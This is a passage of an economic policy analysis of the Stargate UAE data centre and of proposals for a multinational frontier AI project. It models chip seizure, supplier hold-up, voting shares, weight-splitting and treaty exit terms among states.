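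States would also find it harder to sell a stake or settle a dispute with money, since they may care more about access and control. Microsoft could accept Amazon as an investor in OpenAI because its own stake would gain from any resulting rise in OpenAI's value, but a government might refuse to let a rival state invest in a shared project, however much it offered.

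## Data centres in the Gulf: does fast-ageing AI hardware protect the investor?

OpenAI will have less legal protection abroad than it has in its dealings with Microsoft. It plans to operate a data centre in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, with Oracle. The government of the United Arab Emirates could seize the chips there, much as Chile nationalised its copper mines. But AI chips lose value as better ones appear, whereas a copper deposit can stay valuable for decades. If the chips lose value fast enough, the government would gain little by seizing them.

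### The project in late 2026

The United States and the UAE announced the project during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The full plan is for data centres that can draw up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of power, with 1 GW in the first phase, Stargate UAE. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* reported that the Emirati AI company G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the builder and the host government are closely linked.

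Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reports that the UAE's AI minister gave a figure of more than $30 billion for the whole 5 GW campus. The minister's figure almost certainly leaves out most of the chips. The first 200 megawatts should hold about 100,000 chips, so 5 GW would need about 2.5 million. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an older Nvidia chip, they would cost $75 billion.

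The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due to start running in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described this part as almost finished, while The National's commentary *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called its progress unclear. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. By September, Reuters' sources expected the UAE to spread the later phases across several sites, and officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

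In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. The Emirati state fund MGX was among the first shareholders of Stargate, the American project that gave the Abu Dhabi cluster its name. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the American government approved chip deliveries on condition that the UAE commit to matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

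### What each side controls

The United States decides who in the UAE may receive advanced chips. Under the current rule, in force since July 2026, exporters need a licence for each shipment unless the recipient and every user of the chips are on an approved list (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The list contains Emirati government agencies, G42, the related company Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft.

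Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the American government gives further notice. They must become American companies by then or apply again. The rule sets that date only for these two companies, although The National gives April 2027 as the end of the UAE's licence-free access. American officials could therefore stop deliveries to G42 while OpenAI continued to receive chips.

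American policy became less predictable in November 2026. On 16 November, the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies significant compute to companies based in China (The Vanguard USA, *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas*, 2026). Four days later, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He had not yet discussed the idea with his officials (Mollman, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, 2026). Congress holds the power to tax (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*, 2026), so the threat may come to nothing.

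The UAE's bargaining power comes from land and electricity, which are hard to obtain quickly in the United States. Power projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the American grid. In the 2026 elections, about three-quarters of American voters said they opposed a new data centre in their community, according to a poll cited in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Emirati state companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so they can build faster.

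The host could therefore cut off the power or seize the chips, while the United States and its companies could withhold new chips, software and licences. A preliminary deal in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Under that split, foreigners would own most of the chips in the country.

### When chips are worth seizing

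In Thomas and Worrall's basic model, a host that breaks the contract gets one year's output. Seized chips would keep earning money, so the host has to compare all their future earnings with its future share of the project.

Suppose the installed chips will earn $4 billion in their first year, after running costs, and the host discounts future money at 10% a year. If earnings fall by the same percentage every year, the chips are worth

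*E* / (*r* + *g*),

where *E* is the first year's earnings, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly fall. The table compares chips that age slowly with chips that age fast.

| | Earnings fall 10% a year | Earnings fall 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Year 2 | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Year 3 | $3.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Year 4 | $2.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
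| Year 5 | $2.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Value today of all future earnings | $20 billion | $8 billion |

If the host leaves the project alone, the company keeps replacing old chips and the host receives $1.2 billion a year, which is worth $12 billion today at a 10% discount rate. The host would lose this income if it seized the chips, because the company would send no more. Seizing the slow-ageing chips would therefore leave the host $8 billion better off, while seizing the fast-ageing ones would leave it $4 billion worse off. The host would do equally well by seizing the chips or leaving them alone if their earnings fell by about 23% a year. Fast ageing may be one reason for the exception that Kobrin found in high-technology industries.

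These figures assume that the host can run the chips as profitably as their owner did. Without the owner's engineers and Nvidia's software support, it might earn half as much. Even the slow-ageing chips would then be worth just $10 billion to the host, so it would not seize them.

These figures also depend on the host having no other source of chips. If it could refill the buildings with Chinese chips and earn $0.5 billion a year from them, that would be worth another $5 billion. Seizing the fast-ageing chips would then bring in $13 billion, more than the $12 billion the host would lose. Ageing therefore protects the owner only while the host has no good alternative supplier. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China makes such a supplier harder to find.

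Emirati investments in the United States add some protection, because they could serve as a hostage in Williamson's sense. The host gains $8 billion by seizing the slow-ageing chips, so it would not seize them if it expected to lose more than that from its American investments in return.

### How quickly chips lose their earning power

A chip has a physical life, which ends when it breaks, and an accounting life, over which its owner spreads the purchase cost. Its earning power, which is what someone will pay to use it, need not follow either. Whether the chip is worth seizing depends mainly on its earning power.

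In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar (2025), who works on technology policy at Princeton University, argued that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to a company's expenses over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. Kshirsagar worried that the longer period made large cloud companies look more profitable than they were. If the host seized the chips, their accounting life would matter mainly if compensation were paid at book value, as Chile did in principle. After three years, the owner would receive $15,000 for a $30,000 chip with a six-year accounting life and nothing for one with a three-year life.

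The evidence for a short physical life is weak and comes partly from an unnamed Google architect, who estimated that chips under a typical workload last one or two years, and three at most. If so, chips are a poor target even if their earnings don't fall while they work, because $4 billion a year for three years is worth only about $9.9 billion. But customers were still renting Nvidia's A100 chip in December 2025, more than five years after its launch. Nvidia may have made some of those chips after the launch, but three years still seems too short as a general limit.

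Kshirsagar's argument about obsolescence is stronger. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips run trained models four to five times as fast as its H100. Nvidia answered that older chips move on to less demanding work. In a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar doubted that there were enough buyers for the older chips. He also pointed out that a data centre with limited power can earn more by using that power for newer chips.

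By late 2025 the hourly rent for an H100 chip had fallen about 70% from its peak of more than $8. If the fall took three years, it averaged about 33% a year, which is fast enough to protect the owner in the example. On 17 December 2025 the data provider Silicon Data put the rent at $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100.

Kshirsagar's conclusion that these rents covered little more than the cost of running the chips seems too pessimistic. Nvidia's newer chips draw about 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the server, which costs only 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 rented continuously at $2.10 an hour would bring in about $18,400 a year, more than half its purchase price. Staff, cooling, networking and idle hours would take part of this, but a government that already had the building and the power could still find the chip worth having.

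Rents for older chips, even the A100, then rose in 2026. Published increases for the same chips differ, so the size of the rise is less clear than its direction. Hourly rents can move differently from the prices of year-long contracts, and a provider that measures from a low point will report a larger increase. The safest comparison uses one provider's index for the same chip and the same kind of contract.

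Higher rents for older chips suggest that they keep some value when compute is scarce, even after faster chips arrive. If a shortage kept earnings at $4 billion a year for three years before they began falling by 40% a year, the chips would be worth about $13.6 billion, and a government would gain by seizing them. Ageing therefore protects the owner least during a shortage, which is also when a government would have the most trouble getting chips another way.

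### Threats that ageing does not remove

Much of a data centre ages slowly. Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that 60% of spending on AI infrastructure will go to computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to construction. A foreign company that paid for the power supply and buildings would be exposed much as a mining company is. At Stargate UAE, this risk probably falls largely on the Emirati side, because G42 is building the cluster and state companies are building power plants.

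A host can also demand better terms without seizing anything, for example by cutting off the electricity or withholding a permit until the owner agrees to pay more. A mine that closes for a year still has its ore, but an owner whose chips stand idle for a year never recovers that year's earnings. In the example, the first year provides 18% of the value of slow-ageing chips and 45% of the value of fast-ageing ones. Fast ageing makes seizure less attractive but gives the owner more reason to settle quickly. The owner could ship the chips to another country, but they would earn nothing on the way and would need power when they arrived.

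Model weights are valuable as well as chips. If OpenAI stores weights in a Gulf data centre, someone could copy them in far less time than the chips take to become outdated.

A short period of use might also be worth far more to the host than the rent. If two countries were racing to build a much more capable AI system, a year of extra compute could decide which of them succeeded. If the host valued the first year's use of the chips at $12 billion instead of $4 billion, even the fast-ageing chips would be worth about $15 billion to it, more than its $12 billion share of the continuing project.

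### How the supplier can hold up the host

Dependence on new chips gives power to whoever controls their supply. After five years without deliveries, the slow-ageing chips in the example would still earn 59% of what they earned at first, and the fast-ageing ones 8%.

The UAE is sinking money into assets that last much longer than the chips. State companies are building a $980 million gas-fired plant specifically for data centres, and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project should provide another gigawatt of constant power from 2027. Suppose the host expects to earn $1.5 billion a year from a finished site after paying for chips, but could earn only $0.5 billion by using the buildings and electricity for something else. Once the host has built the site, the supplier can take up to $1 billion a year more from the host, through higher prices or required investments, and the host will still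 do no worse by continuing than by switching. This reverses the position in Chile, because here the host government has sunk the money.

The size of those demands depends on how easily the host can find other uses for what it has built. At full load, Stargate UAE would use about 5% as much electricity as the whole country used in 2025. If the chips stopped arriving, other customers could probably absorb that amount over time. The full campus would use about a quarter as much as the country did, which would be much harder to sell.

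Some equipment also works best with particular chips. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), the head of Strataphy, a Saudi company that cools data centres, said that some chips need colder liquid than the newer Nvidia models. Switching to them would cut the saving his company offers on cooling costs from 65% to about 50%.

The United States has eased some terms as well as raised its demands since construction began. The July rule made it easier for approved Emirati buyers to get chips, and it cited the UAE's help during the war with Iran. On 15 November the UAE signed an American-led declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The commitments of May 2025 were not hold-up, because the UAE accepted them before it began to build.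 The July demand that G42 become an American company or apply again came after construction had started, though the two governments may have discussed it earlier. It would be a clearer case of hold-up if American officials asked for large new investments in exchange for renewing G42's approval in April 2027.

American companies would also suffer if their government pressed too hard. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and OpenAI and Oracle want the computing power. A tax on American companies that build abroad might lead them to let G42 own more of the project. The UAE would then have even more money sunk in it and still need American chips.

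Repeated threats could also weaken the protection that ageing gives to American owners. Suppose the host thinks there is a 10% chance each year, after it receives that year's payment, that the United States will end the project. The host's future share is then worth $6 billion instead of $12 billion, so it would do better to seize the fast-ageing chips and gain $8 billion. Seizure becomes worthwhile at any chance above 5% a year. Approvals that lasted as long as the power plants would reassure the host, but the United States would give up much of its leverage by granting them.

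## Plans for a multinational frontier AI project, tested against the models

The United Arab Emirates depends on American chips but has no vote on who may buy them. Several researchers have proposed giving other countries a formal share in developing frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. Four of these plans are detailed enough to compare with earlier joint projects.

### Four designs

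In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban all other training above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that powerful states such as the United States and China would champion the plan, but set aside whether governments would agree to it.

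*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explored a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading AI companies. Belfield compared it to the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else until the next generation arrived, but he would not ban rival projects.

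*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure that cannot stay at the frontier alone. Forethought's plan has nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, matter to chip production.

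| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states | United States, allies and companies | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | Nine founders; other countries and companies may buy in |
| Contributions | Support from member states | Money, chips, talent and energy | Money, compute, data or talent | Money in proportion to equity |
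| Decisions | No voting rule | American government decides, allies consulted | No voting rule | United States has 52% of votes; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and of founders |
| Rival projects | Banned worldwide | Limited through chip sales | No ban | Members stop frontier training outside the project |
| Access to models | Benefits shared among signatories | Remote access, or weights held by licensed bodies | Members choose; probably licences | Encrypted weights split among founders |
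| Exit | No rule | Members may withdraw | No rule | No withdrawal clause |

All four are proposals, and in November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues knew of no direct precedent for developing frontier AI multinationally. They listed related efforts, including the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres and laboratories work on very large models for science, and a Franco-British partnership on training models across separate computing centres.

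### When one member grows faster

Suppose three members run a project with a joint value of 100 in its first year. One member's outside option doubles each year, while the other two members' outside options stay at 15 each.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong member's outside option | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| All three outside options | 50 | 70 | 110 |
| Surplus if joint value stays at 100 | 50 | 30 | −10 |
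| Joint value if it grows by half each year | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| Surplus with that growth | 50 | 80 | 115 |
| Strong member's minimum share with that growth | 20% | 27% | 36% |

If the joint value stays at 100, no division of it can keep all three members in the project in the third year. If it grows to 225, all three can gain by staying, but the terms may have to change. A treaty that fixed equal shares would give each member 75, and the strong member would leave because it could get 80 by doing so.

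The strong member's share depends on the bargaining rule. If the members divide the surplus equally, its share rises from 37% in the first year to 53% in the third. If an outside option matters only when its holder would use it, the strong member's share starts at a third and ends at 36%.

With three members, two can also leave together. In the second year, the members' individual options add up to only 70. But if the two weaker members could earn 65 by working together, the options would total 105, and a project still worth 100 would fail a year earlier. Belfield considers such a project among America's allies, which could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He regards it as a second-best option that would mainly give the allies bargaining power. Forethought similarly suggests that the other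 democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States.

The weaker members lose nothing by waiting in this example, because their own options stay at 15. If the strong member could use its lead to shut them out of AI markets, the weaker members might leave early, like the weakening partner in the first section's two-year venture.

### What determines the outside options

A member that leaves can start from open models, whose developers publish the weights. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues estimated that open models were more than six months behind the best closed ones, though only about three months behind for some capabilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. This gap between countries is a useful guide to the gap between closed and open models because many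 of the strongest open models are Chinese.

If a model's value to its user doubled every year, a model seven months behind would be worth two-thirds as much as the newest one, and a model 18 months behind about 35% as much. Open models thus improve every member's outside option, including the weakest member's. Abecassis and colleagues expect the lag to grow if governments stop companies from publishing models that could help people build weapons. A shared project would then be worth more to members that cannot train their own models.

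Using an open model is also easier than replacing the project. A country that downloads the weights does not learn how to train the next model, and the licence may restrict how it uses them. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military uses.

A member needs chips to train a competitive model. In October 2025, by the count Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had AI computing clusters equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. In an American-led project, the strong member would therefore start with most of the compute. Its allies would contribute money, researchers, and the factories and machines that produce new chips. If the United States learned to make those chips at home, its outside option would improve even without progress in its AI research.

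Rising costs have the opposite effect. The same researchers projected that the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, about 14 times as much as in 2025. They warn that the figures are unreliable, but the upward trend matters more here than the exact amounts. A member whose budget grew more slowly than these costs would find leaving harder each year, even if its engineers were improving.

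AI that speeds up AI research could change this quickly. Suppose a member would need 12 months of research to match the project, then 12 months to build a data centre. If AI made the research four times as fast, the total would fall from 24 months to 15, and construction would be the main delay. A member that left with a copy of the project's model could use it for this research, so the copy would be worth more than the income from selling access to it. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap between leaders and followers to widen if AI systems come to match the best human researchers.

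### Learning and ownership

The designs differ in how much members would learn. At the laboratory Hausenloy and colleagues propose, scientists would work in separate groups and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The laboratory would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries. Members that learned so little would find it hard to leave the project, but would also have less reason to send their best people.

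Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could share research findings regularly. This gives everyone a reason to contribute. But because nothing bans rival projects, a member could also use the findings in a national one. In the learning-race model, that member's private benefits would be high. Forethought's ban on outside training would reduce those benefits, much as Intelsat's rule on inventions did. The ban would also delay any member that left, because that member would have no frontier laboratory running. But companies would do the work under contract, and if they were all American, the other founders would be paying for know-how that stayed in the United States.

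Forethought's plan is the only one with clearly defined shares that could change hands. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models, and companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries could vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project left those shares out of the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

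The separate rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree would become the only check on American control of major decisions, since the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits this rule, so negotiators would have to restore it to prevent a gradual takeover.

The founders' rule also applies to the model weights. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Three founders could therefore leave without taking a usable copy or locking out the others. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. The protection would be weakest while the model was running, because chips normally have to work with decrypted weights, and half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States.

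Belfield offers two other ways to share a model. Allies could use it remotely, but the United States could then cut them off. Licensed bodies in each country could instead hold the weights, which would give allies more secure access and better outside options, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody copied the weights further. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founders and include open release among the possibilities. Open release would settle who keeps the model, since everyone would have it, but outsiders would get it without paying.

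### Hostages and hold-up

Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, to deter the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. A founder that used the switch would destroy its own stake too, so the threat might not be believable. The switches could also do damage when nobody had broken the agreement. If each of the nine founders could use them alone and had a 2% chance each year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, there would be about a 17% chance each year that at least one did. A safer version would let each founder disable only the chips it owned.

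In Belfield's partnership, the allies' leverage is their continuing supply of chips and chip-making equipment. The United States would need new chips for each generation of models, much as Snecma needed new engine cores from GE. But the allies' money would be at risk, because the data centres would be in the United States and under American security control. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project. After the war, the United States denied them the bomb and any say in decisions about it.

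Belfield would begin with a pilot project and let the partners decide on each larger cluster separately, every one to two years. This follows Schelling's advice to divide a large exchange into small ones. However, cluster costs rise roughly tenfold with each generation in Belfield's projections. If three clusters cost 1, 10 and 100, the last one accounts for 90% of the spending. A partner's good behaviour over the first two would be weak evidence of how it would behave once the third was built.

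Votes give only partial protection against hold-up. Forethought's list of major decisions includes the AI's goals, its deployment and the release of weights, but not the price of access. With 52% of the votes, the United States could apparently raise that price alone after the others had paid for the data centres. The bridge powers would avoid this problem by leaving the United States out, but they would still rely on chips from American companies, so they could face the same demands from a supplier as the UAE does.

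### Rules for leaving

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if all the parties consent, if they originally meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions.

Forethought's plan contains an indirect penalty for leaving. Non-member countries that refrain from frontier training get cheap access to some models and a share of the equity. Countries that train their own frontier models lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with the project. If the same rules applied to former members, a country would lose a modest amount by leaving, but far more if it left to compete.

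Finke has given the most thought to exit, though he writes about agreements that limit the computation used in training. He recommends a five-year term, which the parties could then agree to extend by two years. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest data centre construction so far took about that long, and signatories would need time to stay ahead if an outsider started building one. Roughly 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements are longer.

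In a joint project, the notice period would also have to give the remaining members time to replace what the departing member had supplied. Four months would rarely be enough, since even the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre will take a year to build. A longer period would help the remaining members but would delay a member leaving because of a real threat. It would also offer little protection if the departing member had prepared in secret before giving notice.

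A fixed end date also has a drawback because, as Finke points out, developers who expect an agreement to lapse can use its last years to prepare. GE and Safran reduced this danger by extending their agreement long before it was due to end.

Finke also considers making a global AI project a condition for relaxing the limits. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join. It could then demand concessions from everyone who wanted the limits relaxed.

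### Why an agreement might hold

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that even rivals could keep an agreement on AI. They propose equipping AI chips with a secure processor that could prove how the chips had been used. In their model, both sides may prefer an agreement to a race if they see at least a 10% chance that racing would end in catastrophe.

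A simpler example shows why. Suppose two countries each get 50 under an agreement. If they race, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. With even odds, racing is worth 45 to each, so both keep the agreement. A country that broke it first would gain only if its head start gave it more than a 56% chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe were 30%, it would need more than a 71% chance.

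The agreement's stability therefore depends on how large a head start a cheat could get. Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report violations may be safer than chips that also block them, because a country that detected cheating could abandon the agreement immediately but might need time to remove restrictions built into its own chips. Their main exception is a breach that would let the cheat win decisively before anyone could respond. With almost continuous monitoring, such a breach would have to succeed within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025.

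Partners in a shared project are more exposed than rivals under such an agreement, because one partner might be able to copy the weights within hours. That partner would still need chips and time to turn the copy into a lasting lead. Monitoring its data centres could give the others some warning.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a voting rule that would limit hold-up. All the major states would have to approve any change to the rules on the chips, but a majority could extend the existing rules before they expired. One state could then block new terms without shutting everything down. A joint project could use the same rule for its budget and members' access to the model.

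### How states differ from firms

The most obvious difference is that states have no court above them. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many other members do not recognise the withdrawal, but they have not been able to reverse it. Finke assumes that powerful signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations unless they could switch off each other's chips.

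This difference matters most for the lessons drawn from Verizon Wireless and Microsoft, whose partners had enforceable contracts. It matters less for Thomas and Worrall's model of foreign investment, which doesn't rely on a court to enforce agreements.

States may also care about security more than profit, and about how much their partners gain. Suppose new terms would bring one state 20 and its partner 50. If the state counts half of its partner's gain as its own loss, the terms are worth 20 − 25 = −5 to it, and it refuses them. The members then cannot agree on how to divide the project's surplus. But security can also keep an unequal project together. Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could join a project that excluded the United States, because they rely on it for defence against China. They might therefore accept terms that a company with equally valuable factories would reject.

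The models are least useful if one member could gain a decisive lead over the others. In the three-member example, the strong member could pay its partners more to keep them in. But if its lead would later let it take back anything it had paid, no payment or promise of future access would compensate them. They would need protection before the lead appeared, such as split weights or chips that run only with several members' approval.

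The member most likely to get ahead would have to accept those limits while it still needed the others. Forethought argues that the United States might accept them because it would keep control of most decisions. The other members would have to judge whether a say in the few decisions it could not make alone was enough to protect them.
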